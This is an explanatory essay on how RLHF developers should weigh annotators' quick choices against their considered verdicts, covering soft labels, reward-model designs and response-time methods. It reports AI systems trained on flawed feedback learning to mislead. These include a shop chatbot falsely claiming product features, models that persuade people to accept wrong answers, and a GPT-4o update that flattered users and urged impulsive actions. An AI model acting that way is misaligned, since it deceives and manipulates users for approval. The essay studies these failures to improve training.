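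In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see a table of features for three products. The customer, played by a language model, couldn't see the table and had to rely on the chatbot. The researchers scored each outcome by its true utility. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

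When the researchers trained the chatbot on feedback given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution and the chatbot claimed that two of the products had it, when none did. The customer could have thought about the conversation for an hour without discovering that the claim was false.

In another version, the simulated customers learned how their purchase had turned out before they gave feedback, and both satisfaction and utility rose. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation of the outcome helps. The chatbot's sales talk can't influence the simulation, so raising false hopes doesn't get it better feedback. The main results come from simulated customers, but real participants also made better purchases and were more satisfied with chatbots trained this way. For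 advice, whether the annotator judges before or after the outcome may therefore matter more than how long she thinks.

A second argument is that people endorse their considered verdicts on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested something close to this with choices between gambles. They asked people whether they wanted certain rules of consistency, such as transitivity, to make choices for them, and about 85% of the answers were yes. Only about 10% were yes for reversed versions of the rules, so people weren't just agreeing with everything. The researchers then showed people where their own choices had broken a rule they wanted to follow. People changed their choices in 47% of these cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in just over a third.

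This only moderately supports trusting reflection, and later work weakens that support. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the six rules. They found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out.

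A more basic problem with this argument is that an annotator who gives a considered verdict hasn't endorsed it over her quick choice, because nobody has asked her to compare them. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, distinguishes choices that people make after deliberation from "confirmed" choices, which they would want themselves to repeat. In one example, Norah picks an apple when she orders a snack a week ahead, but takes a Snickers bar when the day comes. When asked later, she stands by the Snickers. Ferreira also cites Benjamin and colleagues (2012), who gave 929 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job with more sleep and one with more pay. In 28% of 7,302 cases, what people thought they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose.

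An annotation project could borrow this idea by showing the annotator her quick choice and her considered verdict and asking which one the model should learn from. Ferreira warns that such reports are fallible, partly because framing can influence them. People also tend to trust slow judgments more than quick ones, so the annotator may pick the considered verdict because it sounds more responsible. Her answer is therefore more informative when she picks the quick choice.

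The third argument, a practical one, is that developers can check the reasons given for a considered verdict. If an annotator writes that the year is wrong, a developer can look it up, whereas a click comes with no reason to check. But a reason can be true without having caused the verdict, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. A project that trusts only verdicts with checkable reasons will also undervalue warmth and humour. Developers can inspect quick choices too, though mainly in bulk, for instance by testing whether annotators favour longer answers.

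### The case for the quick choice

Quick choices are closer to the way people use a chatbot. Most users read an answer once and don't write an evaluation of it, so an annotator's first impression may predict theirs better than her written evaluation does. But users also act on what they read, and someone who repeats a wrong date in a quiz will lose the point however well written the answer was. The annotator isn't quite in the user's position, because she didn't ask the question and won't rely on the answer.

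Quick choices should also be a good guide to tone and readability. If annotators rate a joke highly only after analyzing it at length, the joke has failed. But a single quick reading can't show whether a style becomes tiresome with repetition. An answer that opens by calling the question brilliant may charm an annotator who sees it once, but irritate a user who gets the same compliment forty times a week.

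The most obvious advantage of quick choices is their lower cost. The same budget buys many more of them, covering more kinds of question. Averaging them removes individual mistakes, but not a bias that all the annotators share.

This shared pull becomes a much bigger problem once training starts. Among the answers a model normally writes, the fluent ones may usually be accurate, so annotators who choose by fluency do little harm. But training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including persuasive but wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an example. After training, human approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3% in programming, but correctness barely improved. People also accepted more of the wrong answers, and on question answering they more often did so with complete confidence. Models trained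 on a better reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused this.

Neither this experiment nor the simulated shop compared quick choices with considered verdicts, so they don't show that considered verdicts can't be exploited. A model trained on written evaluations could learn to supply details that annotators like to praise. Quick choices are probably still easier to exploit, because annotators are more likely to miss a persuasive mistake when they check less carefully. A developer can test this by collecting both kinds of judgment on samples of the model's answers at several points during training. If conflicts become more common and increasingly involve factual errors, the model is learning to exploit the quick choices.

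### Whether one verdict is the true preference

One way to choose between the verdicts is to assume that one expresses what the annotator really wants and the other gets in its way. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a model of social media use on this idea. They compare the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

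In the model, an impulsive self moves on to the next post automatically whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise, a forward-looking self decides whether to stay. Suppose each post is worth 2 units to the forward-looking self until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards, while the time spent on any post costs 1 unit. If the user wants n posts on average, and a share p of posts trigger the impulse, then on average

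session length = n + p / (1 − p)

value to the forward-looking self = n − p / (1 − p)

With five posts wanted and half of all posts triggering the impulse, the session lasts six posts and is worth 4 units. If the platform raises the share to 80%, the session grows to nine posts but its value drops to 1. At 90%, the value would be negative, so the forward-looking self would avoid the platform. If the share instead stays at half and better content makes the user want eight posts, the session also lasts nine posts but is worth 7 units. Someone who measures only session length can't tell these two nine-post sessions apart.

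This is a good reason not to infer what people value directly from what they do. However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the forward-looking preferences are the "actual" ones. That assumption is natural for a guest who regrets eating the chips, but less convincing for an annotator who quickly picked the warmer of two condolence messages and doesn't regret it.

Infante and colleagues doubt that careful reasoning must uncover a hidden true preference. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then give him perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He now knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. He would still feel drawn to the more prominent option, and he would break no rule of good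 reasoning by taking it. Removing every mistake still doesn't give him a single preference. We also can't assume that the slow, reflective part of the mind has a complete set of preferences of its own. Infante and colleagues suggest that it may have evolved mainly to support the faster part.

They accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff makes a mistake, because which bill is higher doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. The Suez conflict resembles the energy tariffs, whereas a conflict over a slightly pompous tone is more like the cake and the fruit.

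A post on the London School of Economics blog site suggests a sensible working rule. When someone's choices are inconsistent, we shouldn't presume that any of them was a mistake unless we have specific grounds, such as a false belief. The person may have traded off the things that matter to her in slightly different but equally acceptable ways. Under this rule, the developer should discard the click on B, because the annotator didn't notice the wrong date.

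Some conflicts involve no preference worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting responses from people who had no preference, and redesigning the task when people construct one on the spot. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives changes of wording, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what she does. The last sign is especially useful for settling conflicts because it depends on her behavior rather than what she tells the developer. For instance, if an annotator has judged two answers containing recipes, the developer could find out which recipe she later cooks.

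### Whose judgment the label represents

Where no outside standard exists, someone has to decide whose judgment the label should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can have authority to settle a question as representatives of the public. These roles were meant for groups of annotators, but they also help with one annotator's conflicting verdicts. Each role settles the Suez case differently.

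If the annotator is extending the designers' judgment, both of her verdicts are guesses about what the designers would say, and the designers may overrule either one. Coyne classifies Ouyang and colleagues' project this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labelers partly for agreement with their judgments. Designers who put accuracy first would choose A, however long she had spent on either verdict.

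Designers may also know things about the model that the annotator doesn't. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that the ideal labels are the ones that produce the best trained model. In their example, a car arrives sooner by driving along a cliff edge than by taking the long way round, but a car that learns this route imperfectly may drive off the cliff. Similarly, an annotator may rightly prefer an answer that gives an exact medication dose. If the designers know that the model often gets doses wrong, they may do better to train it on an answer that refers the user to a pharmacist, even if she preferred the exact dose both at first and after reflection.

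If she is providing evidence about facts, the weight of each verdict should depend on whether she was in a position to know. Her click is almost no evidence about the date, because she hadn't checked it, and her written comment is only as reliable as the source she used. The developer could ignore both verdicts and look up the year. The click is still decent evidence that B reads better, so it could count towards a separate label for readability. Coyne recommends dividing annotation this way so that each quality can have suitable annotators and instructions.

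When the developer wants evidence about what users prefer, the quick choice suggests what users would pick at first sight, and the considered verdict suggests what they would pick once they knew about the date. Both can be accurate, but estimating the share of users who would pick a given response in either situation takes many annotators who resemble those users.

A single annotator's verdicts count least when authority is at issue, because Coyne finds it implausible that one annotator has any. A group might acquire authority if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to accept its decisions. It could then decide whether a chatbot should prefer plain answers to stories, but not facts such as the year the canal opened.

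Such a group would also need a rule about which of a member's verdicts counts as her vote, and the developer should fix that rule before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer could use whichever verdict suited it in each conflict and then say that the public had decided. Coyne similarly warns that developers could claim to defer to annotators while keeping control, so that they appear less responsible for any harm than they are.

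Unclear instructions can lead an annotator to apply different standards in the two tasks, such as her own taste in the quick task and the company's policy in the longer form. The instructions for both tasks should therefore specify whose standard to apply.

### When users and testers disagreed about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between users' reactions and its testers' unease when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, the results generally looked good in both automatic evaluations and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and measure their reactions. But some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update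 because the users who tried it had reacted well.

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". It believes several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks the user ratings probably made things worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

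This case supports considered verdicts over quick ones at most by analogy. The users and the testers were different people, so it doesn't show anyone's quick choice conflicting with her own considered verdict. The testers also hadn't explicitly identified flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their unease was more like an experienced person's hunch than a written evaluation, and a company that counted only verdicts with checkable reasons would have dismissed it.

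An outside standard gives a better reason to side with the testers. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and within days of the launch it was clear that the model was breaking them. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI had treated the users' approval as authoritative. Afterwards it treated their feedback as evidence, which the company was responsible for interpreting correctly.

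The users in the A/B tests couldn't have represented everyone's preferences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, says that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and that a single default can't capture every preference.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of qualitative concerns, even when the A/B tests look good. One bad launch is weak evidence for giving testers a veto. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy before a launch that went well. The policy is still reasonable if delaying a good update does much less harm than releasing a bad one.

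### Which verdict to favour for each task

A project with several kinds of task needs more than one rule. For factual accuracy, Coyne would treat annotators as sources of evidence. For style, the designers should usually decide, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, though annotators may know more about what customers like.

Coyne would leave political controversies to a representative group, even when they have a factual answer. Who won the 2020 US election is a fact, but whether a chatbot should say so or decline to answer is a question about its role in public life. Contested moral questions call for similar treatment. The group should give considered verdicts, because people affected by its decision can reasonably expect its members to have weighed both sides.

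The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of task. Each recommendation is a starting point that a developer should test on a sample of conflicts.

| Task | Verdict to favour | Outside check | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and code answers | The considered verdict, unless a direct check contradicts it | Look up the fact or run the code | Quick choices turn out to be right more often in a checked sample of conflicts |
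| Tone and humour | The quick choice, within the designers' rules on style | Ask regular users whether they still like the style after several weeks | Quick choices reward flattery, or users tire of the style |
| Advice with later consequences | A verdict given after the real or simulated outcome; failing that, the considered verdict | Find out what users did and how it turned out | Outcomes depend mostly on luck, which favours judging the advice itself; or quick choices predict outcomes better than considered verdicts do |
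| Contested moral questions | The considered verdicts of a representative panel | No check on the answer itself; test whether the panel resembles the public and whether rewording the question changes its verdict | Members who see both of their verdicts mostly stand by the quick one, or considered verdicts follow whichever side is easier to argue |

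## Training a reward model on both verdicts

A developer who has decided which verdict to favour for each kind of task still has to turn her records into training labels. Some pairs have both a quick choice and a considered verdict, but most probably have only the quick choice. She can drop the pairs where the two conflict, keep only one verdict, convert both into a probability, or train a reward model that treats them as separate measurements.

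In the earlier audit example, retests implied that quick choices are wrong about the annotator's preference 20% of the time and considered verdicts 10% of the time. We assume for now that both measure the same preference and that their errors are independent.

### Dropping conflicts or keeping one verdict

The two verdicts would agree on 740 of 1,000 pairs, and 720 of those labels (97%) would be right. If the developer kept the considered verdict on every pair, 900 of the 1,000 labels (90%) would be right. Dropping the pairs where the verdicts conflict would give her a cleaner but smaller dataset, and would discard 180 correct considered verdicts that she has already paid for.

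The bigger problem is that dropping conflicts removes many of the pairs that could teach the reward model to put accuracy above fluency. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs resemble the Suez one, with a fluent answer that contains a mistake and a plain one that doesn't. If annotators click the fluent answer in 60 of these and later reject it, dropping conflicts removes those 60. In most of the 40 that remain, the mistake was obvious within seconds.

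Developers routinely drop pairs on which annotators disagree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those judgments differed widely. They also left out the 22% whose average rounded to "no preference". Weighted kappa between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but much of that rise was automatic, because removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right.

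Keeping only the considered verdict is simpler, and with these error rates it is also the best rule for anyone who must name a single winner for each pair. The considered verdict is more reliable, so it should decide the winner whenever the two disagree. The quick choice can therefore change only how confident the developer should be in that winner, which an ordinary label doesn't record.

### Soft labels

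A *soft label* gives the probability that A is the better answer. Suppose the considered verdict favours A, the quick choice favours B, and the developer had no reason to expect either answer to win. Then either A is better and only the considered verdict was right, or B is better and only the quick choice was right.

A preferred: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

B preferred: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

The odds are 2.25 to 1 for the considered verdict, or a probability of 69%. When both verdicts favour A, the same calculation gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for A and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 against, so the probability for A is 97%.

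The developer can put this probability, q, straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary loss. Training on an ordinary label always pushes the two scores further apart, but training on a soft label stops doing so when A's lead reaches log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.81 points when the verdicts conflict and 3.6 when they agree. In the Suez example, where A already led by one point, the click on B produced a gradient of 0.73. The soft label would narrow A's lead with a gradient of only 0.04.

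(The Suez pair itself shouldn't get a soft label, because the developer can look up the year. Soft labels are for conflicts that she can't settle.)

The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish doubt about a label from closeness between the answers. If an annotator strongly prefers A but clicks B by accident, the soft label still trains the reward model to score the two answers as nearly equal. Repeating the quick choice, as suggested earlier for finding slips, would help separate these cases.

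The 69% also assumes that both methods measure the same preference. In the audit, the two methods gave stable but different verdicts on about 19% of pairs. If the considered verdict is the target, a quick choice on one of those pairs usually differs from it even when the annotator makes no mistake. Allowing for this raises the label for a conflict from 69% to 80% and lowers the label for an agreement from 97% to 95%.

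The soft label for a conflict should also depend on the pair's difficulty. In the earlier example, quick choices were wrong 8% of the time on easy pairs and 44% on hard ones, while considered verdicts were wrong 5% and 16% of the time. When the two conflict, the considered verdict therefore has a 62% chance of being right on an easy pair and an 80% chance on a hard one. The label should favor the considered verdict more strongly on hard pairs because quick choices are much less reliable there.

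Errors that both verdicts share are harder to deal with because no one can detect them from the verdicts alone. If an annotator misses a dangerous omission in a medical answer both times, her verdicts agree and the pair gets a 97% label.

### What extra votes can fix

The developer could also buy more quick choices. If three independent quick votes are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

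3 × 0.20² × 0.80 + 0.20³ = 0.104

If each quick vote is wrong 20% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three quick votes is wrong 10.4% of the time. That is almost the same as the 10% error rate of one considered verdict, so the developer should buy whichever is cheaper. Even two agreeing quick votes should outweigh an opposing considered verdict, by odds of 16 to 9.

The arithmetic changes when annotators share a bias. Suppose that on 19% of pairs, a feature of the worse answer, such as its fluency, attracts quick choices, so each vote on those pairs has an 80% chance of being wrong.

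| Quick votes per pair | Majority wrong, no shared bias | Majority wrong, shared bias on 19% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 25% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 23% |
| Very many | 0% | 19% |

On the biased pairs, adding quick votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A single considered verdict without the bias is wrong 10% of the time, and no number of quick votes can bring the majority's error rate that low.

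Soft labels have the same weakness if the developer bases them on the share of quick votes, because five quick votes for a fluent but wrong answer would look like near certainty.

### One reward with a term for each method

Suppose the developer has 100,000 quick choices and considered verdicts on 2,000 of the same pairs. If 35% of those 2,000 conflict, replacing the quick choices with the verdicts changes 700 labels, less than 1% of the dataset. She would get more from the verdicts by using them to estimate how quick choices generally go wrong, then correcting for those errors across the whole dataset.

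To do this, she can give the reward model a common score u for each answer, plus a separate adjustment for each method:

lead of A over B under method m = s_m × [u(A) − u(B) + b_m × (f(A) − f(B))]

Here f is something the developer can measure about an answer, such as its length in hundreds of words or its number of headings, and b_m is the extra weight f gets under method m, beyond the common score. The factor s_m allows one method to be noisier than the other. Applying σ to the lead gives the probability that the annotator picks A, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Each quick choice and each considered verdict contributes its own loss, and all of them help train u.

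Leave s_m at 1 for both methods. Suppose that between otherwise equal answers, an extra 100 words is worth a lead of 0.5 in quick choices and 0.1 in considered verdicts. At least three explanations fit these numbers perfectly:

| Explanation | Value of 100 words in u | Quick term | Considered term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length has no value | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Considered verdicts value length correctly | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
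| Quick choices value length correctly | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |

In every row, the value in u plus the method's own term comes to 0.5 for quick choices and 0.1 for considered verdicts. The two terms vary from row to row, but their difference is always 0.4. In general, adding c × f to the common score and subtracting c from both terms leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so more data of the same kind can't determine the terms. The developer has to fix one of them herself, normally by setting the term for her chosen target method to zero. She can choose a different target for each feature, for example trusting considered verdicts on length and quick choices on formatting.

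The factor s_m matters because noise weakens every effect. If quick choices have an error rate of 20% and considered verdicts 10%, their typical leads are log 4 = 1.39 and log 9 = 2.20. Quick choices would therefore show effects about 63% as large as considered verdicts, even if both followed the same reward. Without s_m, this shrinkage would appear in the fitted model as a difference in what the two methods favour.

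The model corrects only for features that the developer lists, and a word count can't reveal a wrong date. The 2,000 pairs should be a random sample, for the same reason as in the audit.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of this model on quick and considered verdicts from the same people. But there is good evidence that reward models trained on different sets of human labels can treat length very differently. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one model on English-language labels and another on labels for thirteen other languages. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a version containing a deliberate error and includes concise, longer and formatted versions of each.

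When both answers were concise, the English model ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the correct answer was concise and the wrong one was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The two sets of labels came from different companies' annotators and mostly covered different kinds of prompt, so the cause of this gap isn't clear.

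A Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled labels scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, below both the English model (79.9%) and the multilingual one (82.4%). A developer who mixes quick choices and considered verdicts as if they were interchangeable could likewise end up with a less accurate model than either kind would produce alone. Before pooling them, she could train a small reward model on each and compare how much each one's accuracy falls when the wrong answer is longer.

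### Ratings, choices and reasons from one sitting

HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) is the best-known experiment in training on several kinds of judgment of the same answers. Its annotators rated the answers, chose between them and gave their reasons in one sitting. Across the dataset, the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores.

That correlation describes averages over several annotators, not one person's scores, after Wang and colleagues had removed outliers and the most disputed tasks. It is also weak evidence about quick choices, because the annotators had just scored both answers.

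Plain training on the choices scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and regression on the ratings scored 93.0. Wang and colleagues also combined the two by training a model first on the ratings and then on the choices, with each pair's loss multiplied by the strength of the preference. This model scored 93.7. Without the strength weighting, the combination scored 92.7, slightly worse than training on the ratings alone.

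The combination helped by less than a point on a test of 2,985 comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. That seems a fair reading of these numbers, but the ratings and choices were unusually similar. Quick choices and considered verdicts from separate sessions would differ more, and combining them could help more or do more harm.

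Training on the annotators' written reasons didn't improve the model's score. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to read both answers, write a justification like the annotators' and then name the winner. It scored 88.1, while the same model trained to output only the winner scored 90.0. They suspect that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations, but they also point out that the dataset was small and the annotators wrote in whatever form they liked.

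These results are now mainly of historical interest. The following year, Wang and colleagues wrote in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models. Top scores had passed 95%, and some questions contained clues to the correct answer. In the mathematics section, for instance, results were boxed in the correct answers but laid out differently in the wrong ones.

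### Later uses of written feedback

Later reward models get more out of written criticism without imitating it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The best of these models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best Bradley–Terry model. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the best scores were 75.1% and 73.7%, respectively. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the critique-writing models' best results to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench.

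They need over a hundred times as much computation per answer, even before averaging. That is a serious drawback in RLHF, where the reward model has to score very many answers.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, extracted labels from annotators' written comments. They started with about 40,000 pairs of answers, each answer with up to three paragraphs of comments. A language model listed the principles each comment mentioned, such as accuracy or clarity, marked "yes" or "no" for whether the answer met each one, and quoted the comment as evidence. The researchers discarded principles with no matching quotation and those that an answer only partly met. They then trained a reward model to predict "yes" or "no" for a given answer and principle. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

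This approach suits a conflict like the Suez one. Answer B would get "accuracy: no" and "readability: yes", and both labels would be true. The developer can wait until after training to decide which answer wins, by choosing which principle the reward model applies.

| | Bradley–Terry | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| RM-Bench, correct answer has the better style | 89.2 | 85.5 |
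| RM-Bench, wrong answer has the better style | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 |

Both models trained on the same prompts and answers. In the middle rows, the principle-based model did much better when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, and somewhat worse when style favored the correct one. It seems to rely less on style, as one would hope from labels that list accuracy separately.

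The overall comparison overstates the method's advantage, however. The Bradley–Terry baseline was trained on all the HelpSteer3 labels and was weaker than the models trained on parts of them. The new model beats the best Bradley–Terry score on each benchmark by 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 2.6 on JudgeBench. The researchers also chose a suitable principle for each part of each benchmark. When they used accuracy as the principle throughout, the new model's scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench.

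The extracted labels also contain mistakes. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and a majority agreed with the label in 88.9% of cases.

To avoid eccentric opinions, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every annotator who had commented on the answer mentioned something similar. This filter removed over 90% of the 1.2 million extracted principles. It could be harmful when verdicts conflict. If two annotators skimmed an answer and only the third checked the date, the filter would delete the most valuable comment. Loosening it lowered the benchmark scores slightly, so it does seem to remove many poor principles. A developer could keep the filter for matters of taste and send unusual factual complaints to a fact-checker.

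### Training on response times

Several methods use response time to estimate how strong a preference is, on the assumption that a fast choice means a clear preference. If an annotator chooses between one pair of answers in three seconds and takes a minute over another pair of similar length, the reward model should put a wider gap between the scores of the first pair.

The drift-diffusion model described earlier makes this precise. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With normal caution,

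strength of preference = average choice / average decision time

On the clear pair in the earlier table, the annotator chose A 88% of the time, so her average choice was 0.76. Dividing that by her average time, also 0.76, gives a strength of 1. On the close pair, her average choice was 0.20 and her average time was 0.99, which gives a strength of 0.2. These strengths match the drifts the example started with.

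Response times add the most information when a preference is strong, because the annotator then makes nearly the same choice every time. With a strength of 3, an annotator picks A 99.8% of the time, and with a strength of 5, practically always. A developer would need hundreds of choices to tell these apart, but the average decision time drops from 0.33 to 0.20. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, for simple linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows much more slowly when response times are added.

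In practice, a developer usually has one choice and one time for each pair, so she has to predict the average time from other pairs. Mistakes in that prediction would distort the rewards. Sawarni and colleagues propose a loss that largely cancels them:

loss = (y − (T − t) × r₀ − t × r)²

Here y is the choice, T is the recorded time, t is the predicted average time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the strength from choices alone, and r is the estimate that training improves. When r equals r₀, the two terms containing t cancel and leave y − T × r₀, so a small mistake in the predicted time has almost no effect near the right answer.

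In their experiments, this loss recovered the true rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, including on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But the researchers simulated all the choices and response times using the drift-diffusion model that the loss assumes. The experiments therefore confirm that the method works when faster choices reflect clearer preferences, but they can't show that it works for people judging chatbot answers.

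*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used real response times from 42 people choosing between gambles on snack foods. A small language model was given several of a new person's choices and predicted the next one. With 16 examples, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, the gain was 2.4 points.

This is encouraging evidence that real response times contain useful information about preferences. But choosing between snacks involves no reading, and Sun and colleagues note that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

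Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They use only the order of the times, and compare them only within a group where speed should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's choices. For a faster choice with a score gap of s₁ and a slower one with a gap of s₂, where each gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

loss = −log[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] − log[e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

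The first part is smallest when the faster choice has a large positive gap and the slower one doesn't. The second part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the slower choice. A choice that is alone in its group gets the ordinary loss, so the developer can include records without response times.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data. But ranking choices by real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, even after the researchers grouped the choices by annotator and text length. MultiPref annotators answered several questions about each pair, and the researchers suspect that the extra questions obscured how long the choice itself took.

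The same method worked better when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed. This improved on Bradley–Terry by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. Ranking pairs by how strong annotators said their preferences were gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Speed and agreement can both be misleading training signals for a reward model when people share a bias. The Suez annotator clicked B after four seconds because she clearly preferred its fluent writing. A method that treats a fast choice as a sign of strong preference would score this as a strong preference for B, and so would a method based on agreement if three colleagues chose B for the same reason.

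Quick choices and considered verdicts also need separate treatment here, because people are more cautious when they reflect. In the earlier table, doubling the annotator's caution on the close pair raised her average choice to 0.38 and her average time to 3.8. The formula then gives a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.2, although her preference hadn't changed. A developer who pooled the times would underestimate the strength of the preferences people had thought about most.

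She can test the assumption on pairs that have both verdicts. If it holds, the considered verdict should overturn the faster quick choices less often than the slower ones, after adjusting for the annotator and the length of the text. If it overturns them equally often, she shouldn't use response times in training. If it overturns the faster ones more often, training on speed would strengthen the labels that most need correcting.

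### Checking the trained model

A reward model tends to look good when it is tested only with the kind of judgment it was trained on. The best-of-64 test by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, also used human judges. They either compared each reward model's pick with a reference answer or rated the two separately. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was for each reward model's picks than for answers picked at random.

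| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The right-hand column is effectively a tie, since a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be due to chance. Training on choices had a large advantage when people compared answers, but it disappeared when they rated the answers one at a time. A developer who ran only one of these evaluations would have reached a different conclusion about whether choices are better training data depending on which one they ran.

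Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they converted the ratings into choices before training, so the difference probably comes from the judgments, not the loss function.

Standard accuracy can also hide a lot of bad labels. Wu trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. The average reward margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's) halved at 16.3% wrong labels for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. Accuracy barely moved, falling by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

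Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of two points. If 20% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 73% of the time, and the best-fitting margin falls to about one point. A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair stays the same. A smaller margin is therefore partly the correct result of training on less reliable labels.

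However, when Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the picks improved less as the share of swapped labels rose. The model trained on the original labels judged the picks, so this result measures agreement with those labels, not quality by an outside standard. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as they chose from more answers, but that is no evidence that the answers were getting better. The top score would rise even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight.

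Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and this nearly destroyed what both models had learned. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because annotators are least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while ordinary mistakes would reverse only some of them. The test is a better guide to the effect of a consistent bias on close pairs, such as a preference for the longer answer.

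Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a change of format reversed about 12% of labels, and switching from quick choices to considered verdicts might reverse a similar share. Wu's evidence suggests that a change of that size could easily matter without a visible change in accuracy. Held-out quick choices are a particularly poor test, because a model scores better on them by reproducing whatever bias they contain.

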